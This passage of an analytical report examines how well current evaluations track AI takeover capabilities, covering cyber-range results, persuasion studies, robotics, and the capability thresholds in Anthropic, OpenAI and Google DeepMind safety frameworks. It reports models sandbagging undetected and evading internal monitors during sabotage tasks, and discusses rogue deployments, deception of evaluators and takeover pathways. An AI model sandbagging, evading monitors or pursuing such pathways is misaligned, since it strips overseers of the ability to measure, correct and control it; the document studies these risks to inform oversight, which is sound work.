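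| Pretraining loss over time | Progress in the first stage of training | Later training; the cause of the progress |

METR's assessment at Anthropic comes closest, because it combines the pace of progress with an estimate of AI's share. Its estimate of a doubled pace is still far below the tenfold acceleration in the example above. The assessment also covers a company over a year, so a developer could not run it on a new model before using that model. If the pace is already rising, a measure that needs months of data will give a late warning. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is little help in judging how quickly abilities such as long-term deception are improving.

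### The hardest simulated network

Hacking tests have also saturated quickly. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that evaluators build for an agent to attack. "The Last Ones", an AISI range, represents a small, weakly defended company network and requires 32 steps. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

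AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company network with stronger security controls. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose security design had been reviewed and that had no deliberately planted way in. An agent therefore had to find weaknesses that the evaluators might not know about.

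On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, never succeeded.

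GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It succeeded in all twelve attempts. It might still fail sometimes, but if its true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack by a member of the public. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The error makes the result weaker evidence about whether the models can break into a network from outside. The lack of defenders matters more for takeover, because many takeover pathways depend on secrecy.

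Speed would give an attacking model some protection from defenders. If a security team had a 5 percent chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, it would catch a five-hour attack about 23 percent of the time and a 50-hour attack about 92 percent of the time. The real chance would depend on how conspicuous the model's actions were, which a test range without defenders cannot measure.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges that Irregular classed as "Elite". A model that can reliably defeat one hardened network may therefore still fail against many other targets.

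### Human attackers and escaping models

Zero Energy fits pathways in which an AI system breaks into another organisation to obtain computers, money or secrets. It could also be relevant to a system trying to take over its own developer's network, as in Clymer's scenario. But the developer would already have given that system an account, computing power and permission to run programs, and the system might have helped to write the software that monitors it.

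METR examined this situation in early 2026, with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without humans knowing. Such agents may need very little of the hacking skill that Zero Energy tests, because they already run inside the companies.

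Evaluators mostly designed cyber tests with human attackers in mind, and OpenAI's safeguards reflect the same concern. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. These measures make misuse harder, but they would protect much less against a model that started an attack itself.

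| | A person misuses the model | The model acts against its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The user | The model |
| Access at the start | Usually none to the target | Often an account inside the network |
| Role of refusals | Can stop the user getting help | Little, since nobody makes a request |
| If someone notices afterwards | The attacker may already have the money or data | The developer may shut the model down |

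The same result can therefore mean different things for misuse and for takeover. Tests run without safeguards overstate what an ordinary user can do with the public version, but they are the right tests for judging what a misaligned model could do. A successful attack in a test without defenders is a serious warning about criminals, who can profit even if the victim discovers the attack a day later. It is weaker evidence about a takeover, where the system may have to remain hidden for months.

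A range based on the escape pathway would look more like the inside of an AI company. The model would have the permissions its developer normally gives it, and defenders would try to catch it. Evaluators would measure how often the model gained control of computers without permission and how long it kept that control.

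## Persuasion, deception and independence from human labour

Many takeover pathways depend on abilities such as winning over a government, deceiving overseers or keeping a power station running without staff. Evaluators can check hacking ability automatically, but they have no such check for these abilities. Researchers have studied persuasion the most, but much of their evidence comes from single conversations between a model and a paid stranger.

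### Changing one person's mind

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat with a model that argues for one side, and then rate it again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of people who had a neutral chat. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used this design with more than 42,000 people in the UK and 19 models. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that opinions moved by around 10 points on average. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single written message, depending on the model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

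*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people and offered the best of those people prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinions, relative to a neutral chat, and how much further the models moved opinions.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift they caused | AI's lead |
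|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

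The models' lead seems to have come from speed and volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This style of argument suits a text chat, and a model might have less of an advantage in a spoken negotiation, or with officials who have their own experts and weeks to decide.

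Most of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An AI system that needed lasting support would probably have to keep talking to its supporters.

A takeover also requires people to act, not just to agree. In another experiment, the same team gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by 7 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and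 19.7 in another.

The approaches that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the two effects may be related, but an evaluator cannot safely predict one from the other. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI system looking for helpers could also start with people who agree with it, and a test that measured only changes of opinion would miss its ability to get them to act.

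### Winning influence over months

In these experiments, people had agreed to a persuasive conversation in return for payment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to raise the subject itself. The researchers gave American voters four weeks to get used to a chatbot they had built, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

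The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1, though the estimate for the covert campaign is compatible with no effect.

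Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Those who did encounter it changed their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion. People in this group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

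Evidence from outside experiments supports the same conclusion. Simon argues that it is easier to change someone's mind than to get their attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, a modest saving compared with $100 for traditional methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI persuasion was working in the real world and found none. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, guesses that AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense that includes building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe.

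But Linch also gives a reason to think that experiments underestimate how persuasive models are. Researchers in Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts invented identities and reached the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness. The model behind them had scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated written arguments. The two scores are not strictly comparable, and many people condemned the Zurich study as unethical. But an AI system seeking power would not follow research ethics, so tests that follow them may miss some of what it could achieve.

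The field experiment is good evidence against a pathway in which a chatbot quietly changes the views of a whole electorate, but much weaker evidence against one in which an AI system recruits a few helpers. If one user in 10,000 would do almost anything the system asked, a system with 100 million users would have 10,000 such helpers. About 1,150 people in the covert group completed the final survey. At that rate, the chance that they included even one such person would be about 11 percent, and one person would barely affect the average.

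A system's chance of winning over an institution depends on how many people it must persuade and what happens if someone refuses. In the experiments with debaters, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. If a system could convert each member of a hostile nine-person committee independently with that probability, it would win a majority about 45 percent of the time. If it instead needed five people to join a secret plan, and anyone who refused would report the plan, it would succeed only about 2.5 percent of the time (0.48 to the fifth power). These estimates leave out that real committee members would also talk to each other, hear from opponents and perhaps vote weeks later.

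None of these experiments measured political strategy, which involves deciding whom to approach, in what order and with what offer. Evaluators could test this by having people act as a committee for several weeks, with real money at stake and rival advisers, and counting how often the committee made the decision the model preferred. Hubinger's proposed simulation of an AI company would test a similar skill, but both would be slow and expensive.

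### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

OpenAI used to track persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework*. A model would have reached the top level, "Critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The company's recent models had already reached "medium" when it stopped testing for persuasion under the framework in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI did not make persuasion one of the Research Categories either.

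OpenAI gave two main reasons, which thezvi quotes. Persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm, and many of the problems it causes need society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored how dangerous persuasion could be for children or for people in authoritarian states. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended OpenAI, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon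 or a cyberattack.

OpenAI's criteria exclude gradual harms that people can remedy. The objection most relevant to takeover, from thezvi, is that people whom a model has persuaded may not want a remedy. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also convince its evaluators that it was not at that level.

OpenAI's reasoning works fairly well for election propaganda, which rivals can rebut and investigators can trace. It works badly for thezvi's case, because the people responsible for noticing the problem might be the ones the model had persuaded. Restrictions on campaigning also apply to users and would not constrain a model with aims of its own. But an effect of 13 points that mostly fades within a year is far short of the ability to convince almost anyone of anything. The evidence suggests that OpenAI should have kept measuring persuasion, even though it does not show that the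 company should have treated its 2025 models as dangerous persuaders. Without measurements, OpenAI may not notice when that changes.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the threshold built on its research into how AI manipulates people. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

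*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests of Gemini 3 Pro, which involved 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and either chatted with the model or read one-sided information cards. The researchers told some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave others only a hidden goal.

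In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its responses when instructed to and in 8.8 percent otherwise. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict whether manipulation will succeed. Results also varied between topics and countries, so a low score in one setting is little reassurance about another. The researchers did not test whether a model could persuade a company's safety team to trust it, which would matter more for takeover.

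Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, where the threat is a person using a model to manipulate others, so its manipulation threshold fits takeover only loosely. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information greatly weakened the harmful effect, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy. Both findings are encouraging about misuse, but an instruction to be accurate helps only if the model follows it.

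OpenAI may still change its position. The EU's Code of Practice already obliges it to assess harmful manipulation under a separate framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Deception and situational awareness

A model that is good at deception or has situational awareness can interfere with attempts to measure it. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. Broadly, evaluators check whether a model knows facts about itself, can tell a test from real use, and misleads people when it has a reason to.

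Catching a model deceiving its evaluators shows that it has at least some ability and willingness to deceive, but a model that is never caught may be honest, incompetent or very good at deception. The same doubt then applies to every other test in the suite.

Suppose evaluators think there is an even chance that a model can break into a well-defended network. A model with this ability would pass their test 95 percent of the time if it tried. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 5 percent. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model with this ability would recognise the test and fail on purpose. The same failure then lowers the chance only to about 25 percent. If a model that hides its ability does so on every test, the chance never drops below about 23 percent, however many tests the model fails.

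In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

Hacking tests will therefore work when developers most need them if models become skilled hackers while they are still poor at deception. If skilled deception comes first, a model's failure on these tests will be much weaker evidence that it can't hack, which is a good reason to track deception closely.

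Existing tests are also a limited guide to deception on the scale that takeover pathways describe. The AI systems in *AI 2027* mislead many colleagues and overseers for months, and any of them might notice an inconsistency in that time. This is much harder than keeping up a false story for an afternoon.

### Could AI keep running without people?

AI systems need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which depend on human labour. If people died or refused to work, the systems would have to run power stations, repair servers and eventually make new chips. Several pathways require this kind of independence, including the race ending of *AI 2027* and RAND's account of extinction.

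Independence from human labour is not on Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities or OpenAI's, and the EU Code covers it only in part. METR's 12-task suite and RepliBench both rest on the assumption that people will maintain the computers an escaped model uses.

Robotics offers some indirect evidence. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* model. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

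A 96 percent success rate may be good enough in a factory with staff. At that rate, a robot would complete a job of 50 consecutive actions without a mistake only about 13 percent of the time. That figure exaggerates the difficulty if the robot can correct its own mistakes, for instance by picking up a part it has dropped. But packing parts is repetitive work in a building that people designed, supplied and maintained. Independence from human labour would also require robots to do rare and varied jobs, such as tracing a fault in an electrical substation or repairing another robot.

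Measuring how long a site could run with nobody there, and what brought it to a halt, would be a better test of independence from human labour than measuring the share of work that robots can do. If robots did 99 percent of the work at a power station but only a person could replace a certain valve, the station would eventually stop. Evaluators could begin with a single server room and later include its power supply.

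An AI system would need some parts of the economy sooner than others. It would need electricity from the first day, but it might not need a chip factory for a long time. If it controlled a large stock of chips and 5 percent of them failed each year, about 60 percent would still work after ten years.

It might also avoid the problem by keeping human workers, as the system in Clymer's scenario does. It would then need less skill in robotics and more in management, persuasion or coercion. It could pay many of its workers through ordinary companies without revealing that it was in charge.

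Poor robotics is therefore fairly good evidence against an AI system soon killing everyone and surviving, but weak evidence against a takeover that leaves people alive and working. In the second case, workers could still resist by striking or cutting off the electricity, but only if enough of them realised what they were working for and acted together. The longer a site could run unattended, the longer a strike would have to last.

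## Capability thresholds and the reasons given for them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI research, and each describes a level of ability at which a model might undermine human control. None of the best-known safety frameworks sets a threshold for an AI's ability to run without human labour. A threshold follows from a takeover pathway if the company names the pathway, describes a measurable level of ability, gives a reason for choosing that level over a higher or lower one, and ties a test to it. Most of the companies' thresholds fail at least one of these conditions, usually the requirement to give a reason for the level.

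### Anthropic's sabotage threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns automated research.

An AI system crosses the sabotage threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on its own. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects systems inside AI companies to cross the threshold first, and these could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. This scenario closely resembles Hubinger's sabotage pathway.

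Unusually, the threshold covers affordances as well as abilities. The same model could be above it at a company that lets it train its successors but below it at one that uses it only to answer customers' emails. This is a strength, because most takeover pathways also depend on access. But no test of the model alone can show whether it has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic does not define a "moderate" capacity for subterfuge.

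Anthropic thinks a developer whose system crosses the threshold should make a strong argument that the system will not commit such sabotage. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can rest mainly on what the system cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would also need monitoring, limits on access, and evidence about the system's propensities.

### Double the pace of progress

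Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It reasons that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly. Its models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

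A cost is competitive if it is within a factor of 5 of what the staff cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would count. Some limit on cost makes sense, because models that needed $100 billion to do the work would not speed up research much until they became cheaper. But Anthropic does not explain why it set the limit at 5 rather than 2 or 20.

A dramatic acceleration means double the rate of progress, or as much progress in one year as Anthropic would normally expect in two. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which makes the two together 9 times as effective. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the pace is an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one. More generally, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by g, a year at s times the normal pace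 multiplies it by

g^s

METR's October estimate that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before would correspond to a 65-fold increase. The estimate's confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, would correspond to increases of 27-fold to about 470-fold. Anthropic could therefore be very near its threshold without anyone knowing whether it had crossed it.

The February version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

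Anthropic revised the definition again in July, after people asked whether a model would cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed but would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic decided it would not. It argues that if researchers run out of easy ideas and their progress falls to a third of the old rate, but AI triples it back to the old rate, the trend might continue without runaway growth.

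This answer suits a pathway like Bostrom's, where the danger comes from self-reinforcing improvement. It suits Hubinger's pathway less well, because AI systems that do most of a company's research have many opportunities for sabotage even if progress is slow. Anthropic would have to rely on its sabotage threshold to cover that case.

In February 2026, under the previous version of its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The July changelog describes the current threshold as "difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed any of its thresholds.

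### What happens when a model crosses the line

If a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Otherwise, the policy's strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

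That may be true, but it weakens the link between the threshold and any action. OpenAI, by contrast, has set a much higher threshold for AI research, with a rule to halt development when a model reaches it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two levels for each capability it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development. If OpenAI has not specified which safeguards would be strong enough for a Critical model, it must halt further development.

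| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
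| AI self-improvement | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI justifies its High threshold for AI self-improvement mainly by timing. It regards reaching that level as a sign that AI research may be starting to accelerate, and wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety and security work that the Critical level will require. It justifies the Critical threshold on the grounds that research could advance faster than it can be overseen.

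This explains why a speed-up could be dangerous, but not why the limit is fivefold. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how long a generation might take at that pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Suppose its safety teams need eight weeks to test each new generation and fix what they find. They would fall behind if generations arrived more often than every eight weeks, which is a speed-up of more than 2.5 times. If they could do the work in four weeks, fivefold would be the right limit. OpenAI could measure how long this work takes and derive a threshold from it.

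*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the current version, points out that the High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat, or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that would be either 100 potential attackers or a million. It also calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and the Critical level extremely high, but considers the High level for self-improvement low enough.

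OpenAI also does not seem to have based its levels on calculations of how much harm a model could do. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet the newer framework defines its top tiers for hacking and biology the same way the older one defines its Critical levels. If OpenAI had calculated the ability needed for each amount of harm, it would probably have found that killing 50 people takes less ability than killing thousands.

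### Is a fivefold speed-up too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the Critical level's fivefold threshold comes too late, that OpenAI judges for itself whether a model has reached it, and that nobody can measure it.

The condition requires the speed-up to last for several months, and the critique estimates that a company could make roughly three years of progress before meeting it. If "several" means six, five times the usual pace would give 2.5 years of progress, and reaching three years would take just over seven months. This discrepancy is small compared with the vagueness of "several months", since three months would give 1.25 years of progress and a full year would give five.

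Progress is also unlikely to speed up fivefold suddenly. If the pace rose steadily from the 2024 rate to five times that rate over a year, the company would make three years of progress before the several months began. Another six months at the faster rate would bring the total to 5.5 years of progress in a year and a half. In that case, the critique's estimate is too low.

OpenAI partly answers this by calling the speed-up a lagging indicator and adding a second way to reach the Critical level, which is for a model to be a superhuman research scientist. That might happen sooner, and a model should reach the High level earlier still. But for self-improvement, the framework requires only stronger security controls at the High level. It also does not specify how to recognise a superhuman research scientist.

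According to the critique, Anthropic uses a factor of 2. At that rate, six months bring only one year of progress, so Anthropic's threshold should give an earlier warning, but OpenAI's has the stronger consequence. A company that wanted both advantages could require extra safeguards and outside review at a factor of 2 and a halt at some higher factor, and give a reason for each threshold.

The second objection, about self-certification, rests on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. METR has since tested GPT-5.6 Sol and judged that it could not fully automate AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI also began hosting assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring.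 This outside scrutiny is valuable, but it mostly covers OpenAI's defences rather than whether a model has reached the self-improvement threshold.

The third objection is that OpenAI does not define a generation of models, say how to compare one release with another, or state how many months count as several. The critique instead proposes halting when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This rule would be clearer but is currently hard to apply. Two months is about 350 hours at 40 hours a week. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were too uncertain for an independent body to tell from them whether the model had passed that mark.

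### Tiers for loss of control

The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains OpenAI's only levels for loss of control as such. They combine a model's skill at long tasks with its ability to evade oversight:

| Tier | Skill at long tasks | Evading oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable at complex tasks, but below expert humans | Deceives in narrow situations when strongly prompted |
| 2 | Broadly equal to an expert human | Reliably avoids detection by various methods, including monitoring of its reasoning |
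| 3 | Better than the best experts at most complex projects | Monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion or rule it out |

These tiers cover planning and deception, the two abilities that most takeover pathways share. One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. No published self-replication test includes such countermeasures. But the tiers are still largely exploratory, and OpenAI gives no reason for setting the thresholds where it does. It is also unclear which tier a model belongs in if it evades every monitor but works only as well as a junior programmer.

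Tier 3 is difficult to test for directly, because evaluators who miss a model's evasion see nothing unusual. They can instead tell a model to evade the monitors and count how often it succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of this kind, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected and could sometimes evade internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI has not found that the model hides coded messages in its visible reasoning, which suggests that its evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Whether this counts as the "reliable" evasion of Tier 2 is a matter of judgement.

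OpenAI accepts that such judgements are unavoidable. It decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, then considers other evidence, such as expert opinion and more expensive tests by outsiders. It says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has.

### Google DeepMind's minimal sets of capabilities

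Google DeepMind describes a method that closely resembles deriving thresholds from pathways. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, the company says it analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Neither of the other two companies states this idea of a required capability as clearly.

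The framework does not set out the paths, however, so outsiders cannot check whether the sets are minimal. Some of the levels are not sets of capabilities. The first level for AI research describes an outcome, which a model reaches once people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially".

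A model reaches the next level if, at a similar cost, it could take over everything that "any team of researchers at Google" does to make AI better. "Any" could mean at least one team or every team. If one small team does routine tuning that a model could take over this year, and another designs new kinds of model, a model could meet the first reading years before any model meets the second.

Google DeepMind says these levels matter because someone with enough computing power and a model at the automation level could quickly develop much more dangerous capabilities. It notes that AI systems themselves might do this. It therefore recommends exceptional protection against theft of the model's weights, but warns that this would help society only if the whole industry did the same.

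Google DeepMind also has "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness if it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk internal uses.

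The framework sets no critical level for stealth. Under it, the risk of misalignment may become severe once a model can also accelerate or automate AI research. This fits the sabotage pathway and the early stages of *AI 2027*. It fits less well with a deceptive model gaining power by winning people over, because the framework treats manipulation only as a form of misuse.

To avoid missing a model that reaches a critical level between assessments, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below those levels. If scores on a test typically rise by 10 points between assessments, and a score of 80 would mean that a model had reached the critical level, the alert threshold should be 70 or lower. When a model triggers an alert but still seems far from the critical level, the company may raise the threshold. This is sensible if the test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets the company relax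 its standard after a model has triggered an alert.

Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the levels, because the model should then lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. The strength of this inability argument depends on the quality of the company's list of paths to such harm, which is unpublished.

### The thresholds compared

The table covers the levels most relevant to takeover and, for comparison, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic chose this level because it considers scarce expertise the main barrier to such weapons. None of the takeover thresholds has such a direct reason.

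| Threshold | Pathway named | Level measurable | Reason for the level | Test tied to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: new chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes, scarce expertise is the main barrier | None fixed in advance |
| Anthropic: sabotage | Yes, through AI companies | Partly, and it depends on access | Partly, the harm defines the level | None fixed in advance |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Partly | Partly, the cause of a speed-up is hard to establish | None for the factors of 2 and 5 | None fixed in advance |
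| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | Partly | Poorly | Partly, it allows time to prepare | Yes, five |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Partly, up to the failure of oversight | Partly | None for the factor of 5 | None named |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Yes, but not as far as takeover | Partly, "many" and "hardened" are vague | Partly, it would be a new kind of threat | Yes, including attacks on real software |
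| OpenAI: loss-of-control tiers | Barely | Partly | None | Yes, but none named for each tier |
| Google DeepMind: stealth | Barely | Partly | Partly, basic oversight is no longer enough | Yes, but unnamed |
| Google DeepMind: AI research | Partly | Partly | None for "substantially" | Yes, plus the company's own rate of progress |

### From a threshold to a pass mark

Even a well-justified threshold is of little use until someone decides what test score corresponds to it. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses four tests for the High level in biology, on the hypothesis that hands-on laboratory skills are one of the main barriers for a novice. Each test has an "indicative threshold" based on how well human experts do.

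In the virology test, for example, 36 experts averaged 22.1 percent, and an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent. OpenAI rounded this to 31 percent and used it as an estimate for the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent. The model passed three of the four marks, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High.

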